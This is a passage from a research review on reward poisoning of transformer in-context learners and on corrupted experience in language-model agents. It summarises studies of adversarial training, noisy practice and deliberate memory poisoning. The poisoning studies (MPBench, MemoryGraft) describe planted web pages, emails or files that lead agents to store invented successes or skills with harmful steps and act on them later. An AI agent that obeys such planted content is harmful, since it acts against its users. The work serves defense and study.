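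These results probably conflict with Anwar and colleagues' results on depth because the attackers differ. Li and colleagues' attacker repeats one fixed example, while Anwar and colleagues' attacker adjusts its examples to the network and can use larger values if the network responds weakly. The tasks also differ. Li and colleagues' tasks resemble one another because they share a common direction, so a network can fall back on what it learned in training. Anwar and colleagues' tasks have no common direction, so the context is the only source of information about the rule. DPT's bandit tasks are closer to Anwar and colleagues' tasks, since every arm is equally likely to be the best.

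*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) supports the view that size helps, again for linear attention. In its theory, the largest task shift a network can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, and the number of extra examples needed to maintain performance grows with the square of the shift. Tests on 21 pretrained models showed the same general trends, with diminishing returns in very deep models.

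Additional clean training data does not necessarily fix the problem either. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers an attacker who alters the query but leaves the examples intact. In an agent, this would correspond to a false current observation with a true history. Kumano proves that standard training does not produce an optimally robust linear transformer for these Gaussian mixture classification tasks, even with unlimited data.

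### Conflicting demonstrations

Language models have another weakness when they infer a rule from conflicting examples, called demonstrations. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four models demonstrations of a hidden arithmetic operation or of invented words for familiar things. The models could only guess without demonstrations, so they had to rely on the context. In the arithmetic task, most demonstrations might use addition while one uses multiplication.

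One false demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when seven of eight demonstrations were correct, although a majority vote would have found the right rule. When the false demonstration turned a correct answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the new answer usually followed the false rule (81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B).

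Random label errors are a milder test. *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) found that a trained transformer stayed accurate when outliers were few and small. Demonstrations can also do harm even when all their labels are correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) changes how the inputs are expressed while keeping the answers correct, and argues that an example's usefulness depends on the query and the other examples. Checking whether each entry in a history is true would therefore miss some harmful entries.

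In Jiao and colleagues' tests, the damage also depended on the false demonstration's position, much as DPT's choices depended on the order of its records. To find out why, they looked at the models' internal activity. The early and middle layers represented both rules, and a clear preference emerged only in the late layers. In one set of measurements, the last layer gave the correct rule a probability of 0.53 when all demonstrations agreed. With one false demonstration, it gave 0.39 to the correct rule and 0.22 to the false one.

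They traced this to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information from one position in the text to another. Some heads in the early and middle layers drew heavily on certain positions regardless of their content. Some in the late layers reduced the model's support for the correct rule when a false demonstration was present. Switching off a small number of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. The four models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. An agent's operator could use this remedy only with access to the model's internals.

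## Training an in-context learner against reward poisoning

Training a DPT only on genuine rewards gives it no examples of poisoned histories, so Sasnauskas and colleagues add a second training phase. In this phase, their model, the Adversarially Trained DPT (AT-DPT), learns to predict the best action from histories that attackers have falsified, while the attackers learn to do more damage.

### How the training works

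Sasnauskas and colleagues start with an ordinary DPT, sample 200 tasks and give each task its own attacker. In a five-armed bandit, each attacker learns a shift $\phi(i)$ for each arm $i$ and adds it to that arm's reward with probability ε. It tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bar r_h\right]-\lambda\,\max\left(0,\;\|\phi\|_2-B\right),$$

where $\bar r_h$ is the learner's true reward in step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\|\phi\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of the shifts. A second penalty of the same form limits how widely the false rewards scatter.

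Since $\lambda=10$, each unit by which the shifts exceed B counts as much as 10 units of the learner's reward. With B = 3, an attacker can shift one arm by 3 or all five arms by about 1.3 each without penalty.

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model plays all 200 tasks, starting from an empty history, while the attackers falsify rewards.
2. Each attacker adjusts its shifts by REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that makes choices more likely if they led to a better score. It needs the true rewards but not the model's weights.
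3. The model trains to predict the best action $a^\star$ from the falsified history $D^\dagger$, by minimizing $-\log P_\theta(a^\star \mid D^\dagger)$.

An oracle supplies the correct action for the third step. In a simulated bandit, the oracle just looks up the arm with the highest true mean. The attackers can't change these labels, so the model always trains on false evidence paired with the right answer.

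For the bandit, 20 such rounds added about 0.4 hours of GPU time to the 3.4 hours of original DPT training. The weights then stay fixed. The tests used new attackers for each model, trained against a copy of it from a different random start.

### Results in five-armed bandits

The tasks were the same as in the original DPT, with 500 steps per run. Picking arms at random would give a regret of about 167, because the best of five arm means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 5/6, while a random arm's mean averages 1/2. The table shows regret measured in true rewards for ε = 0.4 and B = 3.

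| Learner | Attackers trained on AT-DPT | Attackers trained on this learner | Random poisoning | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 63.6 | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Trimmed-mean UCB (crUCB) | 86.0 | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 102.9 | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 104.1 | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |

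AT-DPT loses far less to trained attackers than the other five methods do. Without an attack, its regret is about 50% higher than Thompson sampling's. It also has the highest regret of the six under random poisoning, where the five shifts are random numbers within the same budget.

The training works well only if the attackers are good. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained a version only against random shifts. Against attackers trained on plain DPT, its regret was 40.3, compared with 24.1 for AT-DPT and 59.7 for plain DPT.

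The robust baselines are weaker comparisons than their names suggest. Robust Thompson sampling raises its estimate of each arm's reward to allow for an assumed amount of corruption, $\bar C$. The true total in these runs was about 120 units, but setting $\bar C$ to that level made the algorithm do worse than ordinary Thompson sampling. The setting its designers recommend when the corruption is unknown, here 12.7, gave a regret of 49.3 even without an attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues therefore tuned $\bar C$ to 0.5, which makes the algorithm nearly the same as ordinary Thompson sampling.

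Trimmed-mean UCB had a different problem. With ε at 0.4, it discards the lowest and highest 40% of an arm's rewards, so it has nothing to average until it has played the arm five times. Until then, the original version gives the arm a mean of zero and may abandon it. Sasnauskas and colleagues fixed this by changing the uncertainty margin so that the algorithm plays every arm at least five times. These adjustments helped the baselines, but the comparison leaves out Tsallis-INF and BARBAR, which have much better guarantees in the corruption model.

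### Where the advantage comes from

Regret bounds that add a multiple of C cannot explain AT-DPT's result. The attackers see the arm before they change its reward, and against such adversaries the unavoidable added regret is of order KC. With five arms (K) and 120 units of corruption (C), KC is 600, which exceeds the 500 a learner would lose by choosing an arm with a gap of 1 at every step. However, that lower bound is for the worst problem and the worst adversary, while AT-DPT was trained on the same distribution of problems and the same kind of adversary that it faces in the test.

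Part of the advantage seems to come from training on the tasks alone. Plain DPT was trained without attacks, yet its regret was 63.6, compared with 106.3 for Thompson sampling. A transformer trained to imitate Thompson sampling, using the method of Laskin and colleagues, also had somewhat lower regret than Thompson sampling itself (84.5 compared with 97.8, with attackers trained against plain DPT).

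Knowing the tasks and the attack can help a learner disregard rewards that no arm would produce without tampering, such as the reward of −0.9 in the earlier example. A shift of −3 is easy to recognize this way. False rewards are hard to pick out when the shift is −0.3, but even if they make up 40% of an arm's rewards, they lower its average by only 0.12.

If this is right, a larger budget should help an attacker little, and one set of results supports that. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained AT-DPT against attackers with a budget of B = 1 and then tested it with larger budgets. At B = 1, it did only slightly better than Thompson sampling, with a regret of 29.3 compared with 34.3. At B = 3, AT-DPT's regret was 28.5, while Thompson sampling's rose to 107.1. The results at B = 5 are harder to interpret. AT-DPT's regret was 34.9, but Thompson sampling's fell to 65.0, which suggests that those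 attackers had not finished learning.

The attack may also reveal which arm is best. An attacker trained on one task lowers the reward of that task's best arm, so a cluster of impossibly low rewards is a sign that an arm is good. The results in linear bandits, with two features and ten actions, fit this idea. When attackers controlled 20% of the steps, AT-DPT's regret was 1.37 ± 0.94, compared with 3.89 ± 0.86 without an attack (95% confidence intervals). Random shifts don't indicate which arm is best, and AT-DPT handled random poisoning worst in both kinds of bandit. Sasnauskas and colleagues don't test this explanation.

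With 40% of the steps under attack, AT-DPT had its largest lead on the linear bandit. Its regret was 2.5, compared with 37.7 for LinUCB and 37.5 for LinUCB with a margin widened to allow for corruption. The recommended margin was again unusable, with a regret of 110.9 on clean data, so the comparison uses a much smaller one. Plain DPT did worst, with a regret of 70.3. Knowing the distribution of tasks therefore does not protect a learner by itself, and AT-DPT's whole advantage on this task came from training under attack.

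It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to clicks, because a false click looks like a genuine one. An attacker who controls 40% of the rewards can make arms with means of 0.9 and 0.5 look exactly like arms with means of 0.54 and 0.70. A model that had learned how this attacker behaves could still pick the right arm, but it would then pick the wrong one when the rewards were clean and the means really were 0.54 and 0.70.

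### Attackers that adapt

The attackers described so far apply the same shifts throughout a run. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, which are transformers of the same design as the learner. An adaptive attacker chooses each false reward based on the arms played so far and their true rewards. It can make its largest changes when the learner is about to settle on an arm. The table again uses ε = 0.4 and B = 3. Both kinds of attackers trained against AT-DPT for 400 rounds.

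| Learner | Adaptive attackers | Fixed attackers | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT trained on fixed attackers | 88.1 | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| AT-DPT trained on adaptive attackers | 37.1 | 38.0 | 21.3 |
| DPT | 97.9 | 61.6 | 12.1 |
| Trimmed-mean UCB | 85.1 | 88.4 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 90.2 | 106.3 | 9.1 |

Once the attackers adapt, a model trained on fixed attackers has no clear advantage over the other learners in this comparison. Its regret is 88.1 ± 20.0, a confidence interval that includes the regret of Thompson sampling and trimmed-mean UCB. Training on adaptive attackers restores most of the protection, but it raises regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3, which is more than twice the regret of Thompson sampling. It also raises regret against fixed attackers by about two thirds, from 22.8 to 38.0, though Sasnauskas and colleagues call this loss quite small.

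Adaptive attackers needed to control only 10% of the steps to raise Thompson sampling's regret to 102.8, while fixed attackers raised it to 27.8. The regret of the model trained on fixed attackers rose from 14.1 to 44.6, and the model trained on adaptive attackers had a regret of 21.5 against them.

A defender who trains against one type of attacker is therefore guessing which type it will face. All the attackers above trained on many runs of the same task before the test, with access to the true rewards. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes an attacker that learns during deployment and never sees a reward. It observes which arm the victim picks for which features, fits a model of the victim to those choices, and falsifies the features to fool that model. It uses its own bandit algorithm to balance damage against the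 risk of detection. AT-DPT is not trained against false features, and Sasnauskas and colleagues leave other attack types, and training on a mixture of them, to future work.

### Tasks with states

Darkroom2 is a five-by-five version of Dark Room with two hidden goals, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 2. The attacker can add −1, 0 or +1 to the reward in a cell. In Miniworld, the agent sees a 3D room as small images and must find which of four colored boxes gives a reward. The table shows total true reward per episode, so higher is better. The attackers trained on AT-DPT and controlled 40% of the steps.

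| Learner | Darkroom2, attacked | Darkroom2, clean | Miniworld, attacked | Miniworld, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 242 | 267 | 105 | 113 |
| DPT | 216 | 307 | 81 | 110 |
| Natural policy gradient | 237 | 242 | – | – |
| Q-learning | 198 | 226 | – | – |
| PPO | – | – | 84 | 124 |

AT-DPT's advantage is much smaller in Darkroom2 and Miniworld than in bandits. In Darkroom2, it barely beats natural policy gradient, and it earns 13% less reward than plain DPT when there is no attack. When attackers controlled only 10% of the steps, Q-learning outscored AT-DPT in Darkroom2 (280 to 270), and PPO, a common policy-gradient method, outscored it in Miniworld (118 to 111). However, these conventional methods first practiced for 100 episodes in the test environment, while AT-DPT had to work out the task within the test episode.

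In one training run in Darkroom2, the attacker added 1 to the reward at the better goal, so the agent saw a reward of 3. No reward in DPT's original training was that high, and the agent responded by staying in a cell with a low reward. After the next round of training, it had learned to ignore the same attack.

These results depend on an oracle that labels the correct actions for training. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the correct bandit labels with the second-best arm, AT-DPT's regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2, and its regret without an attack rose from 13.0 to 25.9. In Darkroom2, with 30% of the labels wrong, AT-DPT earned a reward of 179 under attack, less than plain DPT. A simulator can supply perfect labels, but a streaming service doesn't know which playlist each user would have liked best. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest training on recorded histories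 with simulated attacks, which would still require near-optimal actions as labels.

### The equilibrium argument

Sasnauskas and colleagues also argue that this kind of training should produce a robust learner in general. Suppose training reaches an equilibrium, where the model predicts the best action as well as possible from its attackers' false histories and no attacker can improve its score. Lee and colleagues' theorem then implies that the model does posterior sampling with a posterior that already accounts for the attackers. If the falsified rewards contain enough information to recover the true means, the usual regret analyses apply.

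What about attacks that the model did not train on? Let $U(\phi)$ be the learner's expected true reward under the shifts $\phi$, and let $\phi^\star$ be the attacker's best choice, with penalty $p(\phi^\star)\ge 0$. Any other choice $\phi$ within the budget has no penalty and scores no higher, so

$$-U(\phi)\le -U(\phi^\star)-p(\phi^\star), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad U(\phi)\ge U(\phi^\star).$$

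No other attack within the budget can then do more harm than the one in training.

This last step is sound, but Sasnauskas and colleagues have not proved that training gets close to an equilibrium, or that being close is good enough. Their results suggest that training ended some way from one. At an equilibrium, random poisoning could not do more harm than trained attackers, yet AT-DPT's regret was 38.7 under random poisoning and 24.2 against its trained attackers. Some of this difference may arise because the attackers were trained on a different copy of AT-DPT. That cannot be the reason for Thompson sampling, which has no copies, but it also had higher regret against attackers trained on AT-DPT (106.3) than against attackers trained on Thompson sampling itself (94.3). So 20 rounds were not enough to find the best attack on it.

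There may be no equilibrium in which each attacker uses one fixed set of shifts. If the model learns that impossibly low rewards mark a good arm, an attacker does better by lowering a bad arm's rewards. Once the model unlearns that rule, lowering the best arm's rewards becomes the better attack again. Games with this structure, such as matching pennies, have an equilibrium only if the players randomize.

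The inequality also covers only the attacks the attacker could choose from. Adaptive attacks are outside that set, so they could raise regret to 88.1 without contradicting the argument. A change in the tasks would cause a similar problem, because the model's posterior is correct only for the mix of tasks it was trained on. *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning* makes this criticism of most offline ICRL methods, which approximate Bayesian inference for the training distribution and do worse when the test data differ.

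### Training on disturbed environments

In *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025) think it is unnecessary to train attackers, at least for disturbances other than false rewards. Their method, ICAG, creates several disturbed versions of each training task, in which a fixed adversary sometimes overrides the agent's action, distorts its observations or pushes a simulated robot. They find the best policy for each version and train a DPT to predict that policy's actions. This avoids searching for the policy that performs best in the worst case, which they think would take too much computation to repeat for every task and would probably make the agent overcautious.

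AT-DPT also largely avoids the second problem, because its labels are the best actions for the true task and only the histories are corrupted. The two methods differ mainly in what the agent has to learn. If an adversary overrides a move in Dark Room, the goal stays where it was and the history correctly shows where the agent ended up, so the agent has to adapt to an environment that really is different. Reward poisoning leaves the environment unchanged, and the agent has to work out the best actions from a history that contains false rewards.

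In Dark Room, Dong and colleagues trained with override probabilities of up to 20% and tested with 30% to 60%. ICAG earned more reward than plain DPT and the other transformers throughout. In a simulated running task with a four-legged robot, it scored 172 against an adversary and 176 without one, compared with 147 and 157 for plain DPT. Robustness therefore didn't reduce clean performance here, perhaps because the disturbed versions also serve as extra training tasks. Dong and colleagues state that ICAG beats QARL, a conventional agent trained against an adversary, in all evaluations, but in their results for the harder of two robot-arm tasks, QARL scored higher under attack, 182 to 169.

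A variant called ICAA trains without the best policy for each disturbance. The current model acts in the disturbed environments, and the actions from its later, more successful attempts become the labels for the next round of training. In Dark Room, ICAA improved with each round but performed worse than ICAG throughout. The method would be harder to use under reward poisoning, because the trainer would need the true rewards to tell which attempts had succeeded.

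Dong and colleagues prove that an ICAG model carries out posterior sampling over the task and the adversary together, under the same assumptions as Lee and colleagues' theorem for DPT. As with AT-DPT, the theorem applies only to adversaries like those in training.

### Theory of adversarially trained linear transformers

The theory is firmer for a simpler problem, in which the attacker alters only the query. Kumano proves that adversarial training can produce the best possible robust learner in this setting, even for tasks that were not in its training data. The proof extends the single-layer analysis in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers may be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* to deeper networks.

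In these tasks, a linear transformer has to sort inputs into two classes. Feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$, with opposite signs for the two classes, and variance $\lambda_i$. These values are the same in every task, but each task rotates the features in its own way, which the network has to infer from the examples. If the features vary independently, the best classifier gives feature $i$ the weight

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

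where $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the size of the allowed change.

Suppose the means are 1 and 0.2 and the variances are 1 and 0.01. Without an attacker, the weights are 1 and 20, so the classifier relies mostly on the second feature, which is small but consistent. An attacker who can change the input by 0.2 can reduce that feature's mean to zero. For this attacker, $\tau$ is about 0.1, and the weights become 0.9 and 1.8.

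With enough layers, an adversarially trained network comes within order $1/\sqrt m + 1/N$ of the lowest possible robust error, where $m$ is the number of training tasks and $N$ the number of examples in the context. More training tasks therefore can't make up for too few examples, or the reverse. Kumano also proves that robustness can reduce accuracy on unaltered queries even with unlimited data. For ordinary transformers tested on pairs of image classes from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. AT-DPT's higher regret on clean bandits might likewise be unavoidable, although Kumano's theorem doesn't apply to it.

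Robust learning also takes more data. An ordinary learner needs one example to get within a fixed distance of the best possible error, while a robust learner needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples to get within the same distance, where $d$ is the number of features. If something similar holds for bandits, a robust in-context learner would have to explore longer before settling on an arm.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study something closer to a poisoned history, because their attacker alters the examples in the context. They aim to explain a defense against jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce harmful content. During training, an adversary may move the internal representation of each example by up to a fixed distance. Fu and Wang derive an upper limit on a linear transformer's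 error under attack that falls as the distance allowed in training grows. They also cite a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training with very few altered examples can give strong robustness, which agrees with Anwar and colleagues' experiments. The attacks that Fu and Wang analyze change the inputs but leave the labels correct. For an agent, this corresponds to false observations with true rewards, so their result on error does not cover the reward poisoning that AT-DPT trains against.

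## Corrupted experience in language-model agents

DPT learns from rewards because it was trained to do little else. A general-purpose language model is trained mainly to predict text and may not learn from rewards in its prompt. If it doesn't, it won't learn anything wrong from false ones.

### Learning from rewards in the prompt

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* that language models can learn from rewards in the prompt if someone carefully chooses what goes into it. They turned five text-classification datasets into contextual bandits. In one of them, Banking77, the model reads a bank customer's question and picks one of 77 categories for it. It then receives a sentence stating whether its guess was right, but is never shown the correct answer. The question, guess and feedback can become part of the prompt for later questions.

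When the prompt contained as many past attempts as would fit, Llama 3.1 8B did not learn. Its accuracy on Banking77 fell from 17% to 10% over 10,000 questions. It learned when the prompt contained only successes. In the most stable version of this method, each past success has a 10% chance of appearing in the prompt for a new question, so the model gets a different sample each time and gives more varied answers. With this version, Llama's accuracy rose to 66%, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 6% to 72%.

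To check that the rewards were responsible, Monea and colleagues replaced the category names with meaningless codes. On a dataset with 150 categories, Llama improved from 0.8% to 27.6% with rewards and did not improve without them.

They also tested false rewards, but no adversary chose which rewards to falsify. The table shows Llama's final accuracy with the original category names and a random sample of past attempts in the prompt.

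| Rewards in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 17% | 25% |
| True, successes only | 66% | 81% |
| True, successes and failures | 46% | 58% |
| 10% flipped, successes and failures | 39% | 59% |
| All flipped, successes and failures | 28% | 45% |
| None | 31% | 39% |

Flipping every reward had about the same effect as removing them all. Flipped rewards would lead UCB to favour wrong answers, but Llama ended up more accurate than it started. Monea and colleagues call the gains in the last two rows negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 25% to 45%. Seeing the questions and its own earlier answers apparently helps the model even without useful rewards. In this test, false rewards deprived the model of the information true ones would have provided but did not steer it towards wrong answers. An adversary who wanted one particular wrong answer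 would falsify rewards selectively, which this test did not examine.

The experiment with flipped rewards also used a version of the method that keeps failures in the prompt. The better version, which keeps only successes, may be more vulnerable early on. Suppose a model guesses correctly 17% of the time and 10% of the rewards are flipped. Out of 1,000 guesses, about 153 correct ones and 83 wrong ones are then stored as successes, so 35% of the stored successes are false. Once the model guesses correctly 66% of the time, only 5% of newly stored successes are false.

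These models date from 2024. In tests of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones learned better, so the leading models of 2026 probably learn more from rewards, including false ones.

A model's existing associations with the names of its options can also influence its choices, even when the rewards contradict them. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a bandit whose arms always returned rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and changed only the arms' names. They measured regret as a percentage of the loss from always choosing the worst arm. With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 16%, close to UCB's 15%. When the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its regret was 79%. In a version of the task about recommending clothes, OLMo 3.1 32B had a regret of 100%, which means it chose the worst option every time. Gemini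 3.1 Flash Lite usually matched UCB, but its regret reached 56% in the clothing task when descriptive names pointed to the wrong item. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

The sign of the rewards also affects exploration. Austin and colleagues repeated the test with every payoff lowered by 100, to −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between payoffs stayed the same, so UCB would choose the same arms as before, but the language models explored considerably more, except where they were already trying every arm. An adversary might therefore be able to stop such a model from exploring by adding the same amount to every reward, even though this does not change which arm looks best. This is a guess, since Austin and colleagues did not falsify any rewards.

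### How one experience becomes a lasting lesson

An agent's experience store adds several steps between a reward and the action that the reward influences. Suppose an agent has to fill in a report and finds an outdated template in the same folder.

1. The agent reads the task and whatever files, web pages or emails seem relevant. Some of this material may be out of date, and an attacker may have planted some of it.
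2. The agent acts, and the system records its steps. The record may have gaps.
3. An outcome arrives, such as a test result or a user's verdict. It may be false, or it may belong to a different attempt.
4. A language model reads the record and the outcome and writes a lesson, such as "use last year's template for reports". It may get the cause of the success or failure wrong.
5. The system stores the lesson, often without the evidence behind it. If an attacker can get text into the store, the lesson may come from an episode that never happened.
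6. When a new task comes up, a search retrieves the lessons that resemble it most. A false lesson can resemble the task as closely as a true one.
7. The agent reads the lesson and may or may not follow it.

A false reward in a bandit becomes part of an average, and later true rewards dilute it. A written lesson usually has no count or average attached, so the agent cannot tell whether it rests on one attempt or a hundred, and new evidence changes it only if a model rewrites it. An agent that follows a false lesson also stops collecting evidence about the alternatives, just as a bandit learner stops trying an arm it has wrongly scored low. If the agent's tasks succeed anyway, its memory fills with records of real successes in which it followed the false lesson.

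### What ordinary errors do to learning

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, measured how much errors at these steps reduce the benefit of experience. Their benchmark, RSE-Bench, appeared in October 2026 and involves no attacker. It has six sets of tasks, including spreadsheet editing, questions about scanned documents and household chores in a text-based game. The agent practices on 50 tasks from a set three times, while one of three methods (ACE, SkillOpt or RethinkSkill) turns its attempts into written skills. Another 30 tasks are used to choose between versions of the skills. Yu and colleagues then freeze the skills and test the agent on 50 or 80 new tasks, scored by fixed programs. The test tasks are clean, so any loss must come from what the agent learned.

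They ran each method with GPT-5.2 and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Practice without added errors raised the average score by 2.6 to 6.5 points, depending on the method and model. The table averages three runs of each of the six combinations of method and model. The agents scored 66.3 before any practice.

| Error during practice | Score on clean test tasks | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
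| None | 71.1 | 100% |
| Irrelevant or misleading remarks in the instructions | 68.3 | 42.1% |
| Distracting files, pages and observations | 67.5 | 25.5% |
| About a quarter of the text missing from the records | 68.0 | 34.4% |
| Outcomes matched with the wrong attempts | 68.0 | 35.5% |

Yu and colleagues report the highest and lowest shares, and the other two can be calculated from the scores they report. They also express the losses as a percentage of the score, which makes them look much smaller. With mismatched outcomes, for example, the loss is 4.4% of the score but almost two thirds of what the agent had gained from practice.

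The mismatched outcomes come closest to reward corruption. Yu and colleagues simulate a system in which results arrive late and the learner assigns them to attempts in order of arrival. Every record and outcome is genuine, but some are paired incorrectly. When ACE practiced on spreadsheets with DeepSeek, 32 of 150 attempts received another attempt's outcome, and 16 of these were successes that now looked like failures. Because the outcomes were only swapped among attempts, 16 failures must also have looked like successes. In bandit terms, 21% of the rewards were false and the corruption budget was 32 units. The overall success rate did not change, so an operator could not have detected the errors by monitoring it.

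Practice with correct outcomes raised ACE's score on new spreadsheet tasks from 79.6% to 90.0%. With the mismatched outcomes, its score reached only 80.0%. On the same tasks, RethinkSkill scored 88.3% with correct outcomes and 89.2% with 15% of them mismatched. The difference may be because ACE writes a separate reflection on every attempt, while RethinkSkill looks at all the results of a round together. On average over the six sets of tasks, however, RethinkSkill with GPT-5.2 and ACE with either model lost nearly all of their gains, while SkillOpt with DeepSeek kept 77% of its gain.

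Case studies show how a false outcome turns into a rule. In one, the agent had completed its task, but the model that writes the lessons received a failure result from another attempt. The model had no way to question whether the result belonged to this attempt, so it produced an explanation for a failure that had never happened and used it to justify two new rules. In another case, 6 of 50 scores in a practice round were wrong. The resulting skills passed the selection step, and the agent cited one of their 11 rules in all 50 test tasks. The stated justification for the rules was a pattern across nearly all of that round's failures, so it was impossible to tell which rules the false failures had influenced.

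Missing text misled the learner in another way. In the spreadsheet tasks, 63% of ACE's reflections mentioned garbled or truncated output when parts of its records were missing, compared with 7% when the records were complete. The failures were often real, but the lessons were about how reliable the logs were, which does not help an agent edit a spreadsheet.

A deliberate attacker could probably do more damage than randomly mismatched outcomes with the same number of false rewards. Random mismatches make failures look like successes as often as the reverse, but an attacker could falsify the rewards for the attempts whose lessons matter most. An undefended DPT likewise lost far more to trained attackers than to random poisoning.

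In a single comparison with ACE on spreadsheets, the lead of agents with clean experience over agents with noisy experience grew from 8.75 points after one round of practice to 16.25 points after three. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, lost less from noisy practice. Its largest loss in this setting was 6.25 points instead of 15.83, though all four kinds of error still lowered its score.

### True experiences that mislead

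A lesson can be harmful even if every experience behind it is accurate. Yu and colleagues tested agents that had practiced on clean spreadsheet tasks. On clean tasks, these agents scored ten points higher than agents without stored skills. When the workbooks contained distracting material, the practiced agents scored 78.75% and the agents without stored skills scored 82.5%. When the instructions contained distracting remarks, the scores were 77.5% and 83.75%.

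The skills contained assumptions about what a workbook looks like, and the added material violated those assumptions. On one task, the practiced agent succeeded in 21 steps with a clean workbook. With distracting material added, it stopped after 13 steps with a wrong result, although an agent without stored skills solved the same version.

Lessons from cluttered workbooks caused the opposite problem in clean ones. After practicing with distracting material, ACE had a rule against modifying worksheets that the task does not name. The rule is sensible in a cluttered workbook, but in a clean one the agent worked out the right value and left it in a side column, because the rule seemed to forbid writing it in the correct place. In one run, this agent failed 11 test tasks that agents with no skills or with cleanly learned skills had solved. In 7 of the 11, it had cited a rule learned from the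 cluttered workbooks. This is an association, and Yu and colleagues note that testing whether the rules caused the failures would require removing them one at a time.

In bandit terms, these agents keep the reward but lose the features that indicate when it applies. The effect resembles context poisoning, except that the agent itself drops the features when it summarizes. If a method works in 90% of tidy workbooks and 30% of cluttered ones, an agent that has tried it in 50 tidy workbooks will correctly record about 45 successes, but nothing in its store will show that the method usually fails in cluttered ones. An attacker could exploit this by choosing which genuine tasks the agent practices on, and a fact-check of the store would find no false entries. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *Practice Makes Unsafe*, in which exposure to adversarial tasks led agents to write unsafe skills.

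Practicing under test conditions did not help either. With distracting material in both practice and test, ACE scored 70.0%, compared with 78.75% for agents that had practiced on clean tasks. AT-DPT did benefit from training on poisoned histories, possibly because its training pairs each poisoned history with the correct action, while ACE has to work out from the noisy experience itself what it should have done.

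### Deliberate poisoning

An attack on an agent's stored experience succeeds only if the attacker gets a false entry into the store and the agent then retrieves it and acts on it. Studies measure different parts of this process, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text enters an agent's memory. The agent may save something because a message tells it to, or because it has standing instructions to keep useful information. It may also save a summary when its context is full, or turn a completed task into a reusable skill. An attacker can use all four without access to the memory store or the user's account, by placing content in a web page, email or file that the agent will read.

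Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases. Each one checks whether the false content reaches the memory and, if it does, whether it affects the agent's response to a related request in a later session. The table covers four of the six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Dash and colleagues calculate the rate of affected responses only from entries that reached the memory. The table therefore shows that rate multiplied by the rate at which entries reached the memory, which gives the share of all attempts that changed later behavior.

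| False content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and later followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and later followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of a past success that never happened | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| Skill with a harmful step | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 36% |
| Made-up fact | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| Instruction to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |

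The first two rows are the closest to corrupted experience. An invented success is like a fake record in a bandit's log, because it reports a good reward for an action the agent never took. A poisoned skill may become more harmful with use, because Hermes revises its skills after using them and treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed. Later revisions can then build on the harmful step. Dash and colleagues describe this as a weakness of the design and do not measure how fast it develops.

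Hermes was much easier to poison than OpenClaw, mainly because it saves more to memory and loads that memory into the model's context at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. The test favors the attacker somewhat, since the later request is always related to the false entry.

False entries can have far more influence than their share of the store suggests. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tested a data-analysis agent that runs code it finds in documentation. A poisoned document made the agent build a store of 110 records, of which 100 described sound practice and ten presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as past successes. The ten bad records were 9% of the store, but over 12 ordinary requests they made up 23 of the 48 retrievals (48%). For an agent that reads only a few entries per task, the relevant ε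 is the share of false entries among those it retrieves. An attacker can raise that share by writing entries that resemble common requests.

Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval. The attack also needs an agent that runs code from an untrusted document, and an attacker who can get an agent to do that could cause harm more directly.

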